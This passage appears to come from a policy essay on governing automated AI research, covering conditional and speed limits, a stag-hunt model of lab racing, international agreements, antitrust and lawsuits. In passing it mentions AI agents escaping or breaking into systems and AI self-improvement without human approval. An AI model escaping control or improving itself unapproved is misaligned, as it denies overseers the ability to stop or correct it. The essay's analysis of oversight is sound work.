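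Mowshowitz thinks Amodei should say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country. If he would, he objects to slowing down unilaterally. If he wouldn't, his argument must depend more on the benefits of AI or on his confidence that labs can build it safely, and evidence about China can't settle whether he is right.

### Limits that start only if something happens

Fist and colleagues propose waiting for evidence of danger before redirecting research. The government would first decide which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a lab passed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to other work, such as helping more people use existing AI, making automated research safer, or making society better able to cope with it.

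Under this plan, AI might still improve much faster than it does today. Fist and colleagues emphasise the benefits of progress, such as new medicines, and want to avoid a panicked response later, such as a broad ban on new data centres. They therefore recommend preparations that would be useful even if automation proves less dangerous than feared. For example, the government's testing centre and industry would jointly develop ways to verify what AI chips are doing, and build a data centre in which outsiders could check everything.

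Conditional limits appeal to people who disagree about the future, because those who expect no danger also expect the condition never to be met. But they may disagree once they have to choose a threshold, given how often Anthropic has revised its own. A limit can also take effect too late if the change its threshold measures happens within weeks. Fist and colleagues don't claim to have settled the numbers, and early work on measurement would make them easier to choose. Even so, encouragement may not be enough to get a lab that gains a lot from automated research to give it up.

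GovAI's September paper recommends that policymakers develop stronger controls, including a limit on how fast AI capabilities grow and the option to monitor high-stakes AI research experiments and shut them down. Some research would have to take place in secure environments, such as networks with no outside connection.

Under a speed limit, a lab could eventually build a model of any capability, even if safety research had made no progress, as long as it didn't get there too quickly. Under Pachocki's common limit, labs could race up to a certain point but would then have to wait for a safety milestone. A government could combine the two, so that labs approached each common limit slowly enough to notice problems on the way. Both need a reliable measure of capability, and a speed limit also needs frequent measurements of internal models, since a lab might improve its models several times between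 public releases.

The power to shut down an experiment could deal with dangers that nobody predicted when setting a limit. It would help only if outsiders knew about the experiment while it was still running and someone had the authority to act within minutes or hours. OpenAI's central off switch suggests that shutdown is technically possible for at least some systems. Getting a quick decision is harder, because the official making it may understand the experiment less well than the people running it.

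### When one lab starts because another might

A lab may think fully automated research is too dangerous and start it anyway because it expects a rival to. This can make sense in a simple game where two labs each choose to start now or wait until they know how to do the research safely. Each lab prefers to wait if the other waits, but would rather start too than let the other start alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt.

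Let W be the value to a lab if both it and its rival wait, S if it starts alone, R if both start, and L if only the rival starts. The lab does better by starting if it thinks the rival's chance of starting is greater than (W − S) / ((W − S) + (R − L)). W − S is what the lab loses by starting when the rival waits, and R − L is what it gains by starting when the rival also starts.

The values in this table are invented, on a scale from 0 to 100.

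| What the lab believes | W | S | R | L | It starts if it thinks the rival's chance of starting is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting is risky, and losing is bad | 100 | 80 | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Starting is as risky, but losing is worse | 100 | 80 | 40 | 0 | 33% |
| Starting is very dangerous for everyone | 100 | 40 | 25 | 20 | 92% |

In the second row, the lab would start even though it thought its rival had a 60% chance of waiting. Both labs could hold this view, prefer waiting, and still start. Suspicion can also lead to more suspicion, because a lab that learns its rival thinks it is likely to start has to allow for the rival starting first.

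The third row shows why people who agree about the danger find it easier to cooperate. They gain very little by matching a rival's recklessness, so they would do it only if they were very suspicious of the rival. Evidence that automated research is dangerous could therefore help prevent a race, if both labs believe it.

For labs in any of these rows, an agreement could work without heavy penalties, as long as it made each lab confident enough that the other was waiting. This is a strong argument for Amodei's embedded evaluators, and for telling each lab the results of the checks on its rivals. Checks wouldn't be enough for a lab that would prefer to start even if its rival waited (S is higher than W). Such a lab would start whatever it believed about the rival, and only a penalty or a change of mind would stop it.

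The game leaves out that real labs can start gradually, that there are more than two of them, and that a lab may not know how dangerous its own research is. With more labs, each has to trust several others at once. If each of four rivals independently has a 10% chance of starting, there is a 34% chance that at least one will.

### Agreements between countries

Some Chinese and Western scientists have agreed in principle that an AI system should copy or improve itself only if people explicitly approve the step and help with it. This was one of the red lines in a statement from the March 2024 Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between researchers. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao.

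Such a line is easy to support partly because it allows so much. When Google used AlphaEvolve to speed up part of Gemini's training, people chose the task and adopted the result, so the work was probably permitted. A lab could automate much more and still have someone approve each new model. The statement didn't bind any government or company, but it does rule out a process that nobody approves, and it showed that prominent scientists from rival countries could agree on that.

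Governments have so far agreed to talk. The White House announced an AI incident hotline with China in September 2026, and Amodei welcomed it. The hotline could prevent one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit research. Fist and colleagues want the two governments to use their AI dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in capabilities and prepare ways to verify them.

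The first political reactions to Amodei's plan were discouraging. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Amodei made that reading easier by offering coordination while supporting stricter controls on chip exports. He would probably answer that the controls give China a reason to negotiate, but they also give Chinese officials reason to doubt they would be equal partners.

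MIRI's researchers have drafted a much stricter agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law, and monitors those between 10^22 and 10^24. Countries would keep large groups of AI chips in registered facilities, where inspectors could check how the chips were used.

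Limits on training runs would weaken as methods improved. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' central estimate is that methods become 2.8 times as efficient each year. At that rate, a training run at MIRI's limit three years from now would match one that needs 22 times as much computing power today. MIRI therefore wants to restrict the research as well. Its draft covers research on making general AI models more capable or efficient and on designing better AI chips. It also covers research on training models on scattered or consumer hardware, because that could help people hide a training run from inspectors.

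A division of the agreement's technical body would classify this research as controlled or banned. Countries would have to monitor controlled research and give the division access to it, and would have to prohibit banned research. The division could revise its list as the field changed, so the ban could cover methods invented after countries signed.

To check compliance, a national agency in each country would keep in touch with researchers who work close to the restricted areas. International inspectors could interview these researchers and place auditors in their organisations. Whistleblowers would receive protection, and countries could use their own intelligence services to look for secret projects.

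The ban would cover most ordinary AI research, as would a rule copied from biology. In the United States, a ban on publishing methods would face the constitutional objections that Bernstein raised against licences for encryption code. A few researchers with ordinary computers could also work on an idea and leave little for inspectors to find.

MIRI's proposal combines the research ban with control of chips. Testing a method for training the largest models requires a large trial, and inspectors would monitor the computers capable of running one. This would protect much less against research on agents' scaffolds, which needs no large trial. MIRI's researchers also acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement. Supporters can reply that a draft is already useful, because without one, countries that suddenly wanted to stop would have to write the rules during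 a crisis.

International limits could last much longer than American ones. The AI Futures Project thinks they could gain years or even decades, since no country would have to fear that another was catching up. But a long agreement might leave countries with a large stock of chips that they weren't using to improve AI. If the agreement collapsed, they could put all those chips into AI research at once, and progress could be very fast. To address this, the AI Futures Project proposes an arrangement it calls "mutually assured compute destruction".

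## Who should hold the decision?

Each of these limits needs somebody to set it, judge whether a lab has reached it, and change it if it is wrong. Whoever does this must understand the research, know what is happening inside the lab, and act in time. Approving a giant training run could take a few weeks without much harm, but someone may have to stop an escaped agent within minutes. A decision-maker who profits from the research will find it harder to refuse, and one who answers only to the company can ignore the people outside it who bear the risk.

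It is hard for any decision-maker to pass all five of these tests: technical knowledge, access to the facts, speed, independence from the profits, and accountability to those affected. Today, each lab's executives and board decide for that lab alone. This would be a problem even if every lab were careful and honest.

### When the most optimistic lab decides

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg consider groups whose members all want to do good and can each act alone. Suppose several labs have the same result, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each lab estimates the harm separately, and some estimates are too low. One paper is enough to make the result public, so the lab with the lowest estimate decides for everyone.

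If ten labs each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a result safe to publish, the chance that at least one publishes it is 65% (1 − 0.9^10). If the labs took a majority vote instead, at least six would have to make the same mistake, which has about a 1 in 7,000 chance of happening.

Giving every lab a veto creates the opposite problem, because one lab's mistake can block safe research. If ten labs each independently have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe result dangerous, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them blocks it.

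The 65% figure depends on the labs making independent mistakes, which they probably don't, because they read the same papers, hire each other's staff and run similar tests. Suppose there is a 5% chance that all ten labs make the same mistake, and the rest of each lab's 10% error is independent. The chance that at least one lab publishes falls to 45%, but the chance that a majority vote goes wrong rises to about 5%, because voting can't correct a mistake that all the labs share.

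The model also assumes that a lab publishes whenever it thinks publishing is safe. A lab usually gains more from keeping a faster training method secret, so perhaps only one or two of the ten labs would want to publish. The curse seems more relevant to internal use, because a lab that thinks automated research is safe has a strong commercial reason to start it. When one lab starts, the others face pressure to follow, even though they don't get its method.

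Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that when each member of a group can act alone, a member should treat the others' restraint as evidence against acting. This works poorly between AI companies, since a rival's silence may only mean that it is protecting its profits. A vote among the companies would also reveal the method to competitors. Review by an outside body could avoid this.

### How the candidates compare

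The ratings in the table are judgements, and a well-designed body could improve on some of them.

| Who decides | Technical knowledge | Access to the facts | Speed | Independence from the profits | Accountable to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | High | Their own projects | Days | Low if they own shares | Their employer |
| Company executives and boards | High, through their staff | Nearly complete | Minutes to days | Low | Mostly shareholders |
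| Conferences and journals | High | Submitted papers only | Months | Mixed, since many reviewers work for labs | Other scientists |
| Government agency | Often low at first | Whatever the law lets it demand | Weeks or months | High | Voters, through elected officials |
| Licensed private regulator | Potentially high | Whatever its licence guarantees | Days or weeks | Moderate, since labs pay it | The government that licenses it |
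| Industry standards body | High | Whatever labs share | Weeks | Low to moderate | Its members, and any government supervisor |
| International body | Moderate | Whatever countries allow | Months or longer | High, but national interests intrude | Member governments |

Researchers are often the first to notice a danger, but they can do little except object, refuse or leave. Alex Turner, who resigned from Google DeepMind in 2026, says more than 250 of its employees signed a petition asking Google's chief scientist to fight a military contract. Google signed the contract anyway. Conferences and journals have the expertise to judge a training method, but by the time they see a paper, the lab may have been using the method for a year.

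A government agency could demand information that no outsider can get now, but it would still have to understand it. Gioino reports that investigators of this year's incidents used AI tools to read the agents' records, and that Alan Chan of GovAI called those tools "super, super unreliable". Access to every log is of limited use if nobody can read them all and the software that summarises them makes mistakes.

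An international body would be the most accountable to people outside the United States, who make up most of those an AI catastrophe could harm and who can't vote for the officials who would supervise an American agency. But it would probably be the slowest to act, and it would depend on governments to enforce its decisions.

### Private regulators and a standards body

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose combining public authority with private expertise. The government would decide what outcomes it wants and license private companies as regulators to achieve them. Each AI developer would have to hire one of them and obey its rules. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would check their results and withdraw the licence of any that failed.

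Labs might hire the most lenient regulator. The threat of losing its licence could keep a regulator from being too lenient where harm is common enough to count, as it is with car accidents. The threat is weaker when the harm is a catastrophe that may never happen, because a lenient regulator and a strict one would have the same record until it did. The market would also be tiny. With five frontier labs and three regulators, losing one client could cost a regulator half its income or more. The government could reduce the pressure to keep clients by assigning regulators to labs and setting their fees, though this would give up much of the competition that the proposal relies on.

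Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, prefers a single standards body. His proposal in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (2026) is based on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Performance on technical benchmarks would determine which companies count as frontier labs. At first, these labs would voluntarily share each model with the body up to 30 days before releasing it. The body could later become stricter and, if necessary, coordinate a slowdown between the labs.

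A body with the labs' cooperation could quickly gain good technical knowledge, and its tests could keep up with new models better than a statute could. But its 30-day review, like the federal government's, would miss models that labs never release, as several critics pointed out when Hassabis published the essay. Nate Soares of MIRI also complained that the plan covers how to find out whether models are dangerous but not what to do when they are. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network thinks the body would be better than nothing but would need a government regulator to oversee it, as the SEC oversees FINRA.

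### The case against outside control

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, opposes government standards for automated AI research at present, though he accepts that such research could have enormous consequences. Ball (2026) argues in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* that officials don't know enough to write standards that improve on what labs already do, and that their standards would more likely make safety worse. He also expects that more advanced AI will soon change which standards are possible and desirable, so rules written now could quickly become obsolete.

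This argument is good against detailed technical rules but weaker against outside checks. Ball objects that nobody verifies whether labs follow their own safety plans. He wants something like financial auditing, in which private firms check a company's accounts against standards that another private body writes and a federal agency oversees. By his rough estimate, an audit costs a public company less than 0.1% of its revenue. An audit of AI research might cost a lab more, because the profession and its standards don't exist yet. Ball also wrote in February 2026, before the July attack on Hugging Face gave people more reason to doubt the labs' own practices.

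Large companies could also capture a regulator, getting it to serve their interests. A lab with hundreds of lawyers can cope with rules that would ruin a newcomer, and its staff may be the only people with enough expertise to write those rules. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, therefore rejects any new regulatory system likely to concentrate power in a few companies. One answer is to apply the rules only to labs above a high threshold of computing power or revenue. Labs also already make these decisions themselves, so a captured regulator might be no more lenient than the present system, though it could still be worse if it kept competitors out and gave the public false confidence.

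Officials might misuse their power even if no company influenced them. A president who could halt a lab's research could threaten to do so unless the company dropped a lawsuit or helped with surveillance. In 2026 the Pentagon threatened Anthropic during a dispute over the company's limits on military use, so this fear has some basis. Written grounds, equal rules for every lab and a quick appeal to a court would make abuse harder. These protections also slow decisions, and an agency that must act within minutes can't wait for a judge. The law could let the agency stop an experiment for a few days and require a court's approval for anything longer.

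University scientists worry about losing the freedom to choose and publish their own research. A rule that covers only the largest training runs would affect almost none of them, since universities can't afford such runs. Research on agents is harder to regulate because a small team can do it cheaply. A law that included small projects would affect thousands of people whose work poses little risk. Exempting those projects would miss some research that speeds up AI development, but the exemption still seems worthwhile for most university research.

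The last objection is that rivals abroad would keep going. How much this matters depends on the kind of control. If Chinese labs are 4 to 8 months behind, as the AI Futures Project estimates, one 30-day review would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the American lead. Three reviews a year could use up most of a four-month lead if labs did nothing useful while they waited. An open-ended ban would make it much harder to stay ahead.

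### The case against leaving it to the labs

A lab that speeds up its research keeps most of the reward, but much of the possible harm would fall on other people. In its *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Irreplaceable Education Fund cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Shareholders can't lose more than they invested, so even a company that weighed its own losses carefully would take more risk than the public would want.

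Outsiders also have to judge the labs by what the labs tell them. "We can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models," Chan told reporters, according to Gioino. Chan thinks the tests labs publish before a release may not represent how the labs have used the model.

The labs' best reply is that they know the technology, would suffer badly from a disaster, and have already paused work to their own disadvantage. Many of their leaders seem sincerely worried. But sincere people can misjudge a risk when they stand to gain from taking it, and a lab that fears a less careful rival can persuade itself that going faster is the responsible choice.

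A company's conflict of interest matters more because the decision also affects people outside the company. Kelsey Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic are putting more of their effort into automating their own research. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Piper is convinced that people would try to stop the labs if they understood what the labs intend. She may be wrong, but people need to know about the plan before they can object to it.

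Automation could also remove one of the few limits on an executive's power. A chief executive who wants to do something reckless today needs hundreds of skilled employees to help, and any of them can refuse, resign or alert a journalist. If AI systems did the research, the same person might need only a handful of people. The leaders of a lab far ahead of its rivals would then have an advantage, perhaps even over governments, that nobody had voted to give them.

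Opponents of regulation can reply that government control could concentrate power further. Several labs at least compete with each other, while a government that controlled all of them could use the most capable AI against its critics. This danger is real, but it mostly counts against letting the state run the research. An agency that can refuse a training run but has no models of its own gains far less power than one that commands the labs.

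The candidates could share the decision. A lab's staff could keep deciding on small trials and stop experiments in an emergency. Before a large training run or a big expansion of automated research, an outside evaluator could check the lab's evidence and an agency could refuse permission, subject to appeal. The agency would draw on the evaluator's knowledge, and its authority wouldn't depend on the lab's invitation. Sharing the decision would add delay and make it easier for those involved to blame each other if something went wrong.

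### Does antitrust law stop labs from agreeing on limits?

Any lab may slow down on its own, but American law makes it risky for rivals to agree to slow down together. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements automatically, including those in which competitors simply agree to produce less. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

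*AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a restriction on output. If it did, a safety motive would probably not make the agreement lawful. Labs would face less legal risk if they invested jointly in safety research while each set its own development schedule.

A 1978 Supreme Court case is discouraging for the labs. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price and argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe work. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. A lab could answer that AI companies, unlike the engineers, have evidence of catastrophe, but relying on that untested distinction would be a large legal risk.

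Accounts differ on how much protection the labs want. Dario Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies approaching Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind needed no waiver, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Those talks appeared to be about safety cooperation, not a general slowdown, so even if he is right, it remains unsettled whether labs are allowed to agree on limits.

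Officials have been sceptical. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the largest companies from competitors. It also reports that Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, was friendlier and offered to meet any lab with a specific concern. Woodward referred to a 2014 government statement that reassured companies about sharing technical information on cyberattacks. It is a good precedent for telling a rival how an agent escaped, but it doesn't clearly cover agreements on how fast to develop models or when to release them.

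The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted unnamed antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted guidance, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department states whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. One said that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that harm competition. Hanley and Rao (2026) go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, calling the request for an exemption a ruse.

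A letter from the Justice Department wouldn't stop customers from suing. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this reduces the value of their subscriptions. Their evidence includes the public replies in which the other companies' leaders endorsed the essay that day, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Praise for an essay is fairly weak evidence of a deal, since none of the companies is known to have promised the others a specific limit. The subscribers accept that a lab may slow down on its own. They also don't object to labs asking the government for regulation, according to *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust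 laws* (Fortune, 2026).

Congress could give firmer protection. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed letting AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to take their data. Asianet Newsable relays a report that the proposal is now part of the annual defence bill. As described there, it would help labs warn each other but wouldn't authorise them to agree to limit how fast they develop AI.

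A government limit on every lab would mostly avoid the problem, because the labs wouldn't be agreeing among themselves. Government inspectors could also reassure each lab that its rivals were complying, with less risk of safety talks turning into a cartel.

### Asking a court to stop development

On 12 November 2026 Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI asked the San Francisco Superior Court to take the decision away from the labs. The four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business to stop them from developing or deploying new AI models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The order they seek would also bar AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones, EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable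 AI Systems* (2026) reports.

The nonprofit plaintiffs, including Irreplaceable Education Fund, rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. They argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance by endangering public health and interfering with other people's computer systems. They cite as evidence this year's incidents and the executives' own warnings, including Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". They also allege that the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent further harm. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) found no ruling on these allegations as of 13 November.

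The nonprofits first have to show that they can sue. California lets private parties use this law only if they lost money or property because of the practice, and the groups say they had to divert resources from other work. They would then have to persuade a judge that past break-ins by AI agents justify stopping research that has not yet hurt anyone. An executive's warning helps show that the company knew of a risk, but it doesn't prove how large the risk is.

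State governments are asking courts for narrower orders. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that the request is still pending. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure the models share human values. OpenAI replied to Florida that rules should cover the whole industry, not one company.

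A judge has no stake in the labs' profits and can order them to hand over internal documents that most outsiders can't see. But judges aren't experts in AI, lawsuits can take years, and an order would bind only the companies in the case. If a judge did order a freeze on new development, someone would still have to decide which training runs it covered and when the labs could start again. The judge could appoint an expert to supervise this, but that expert would need the same knowledge and access as any other regulator.
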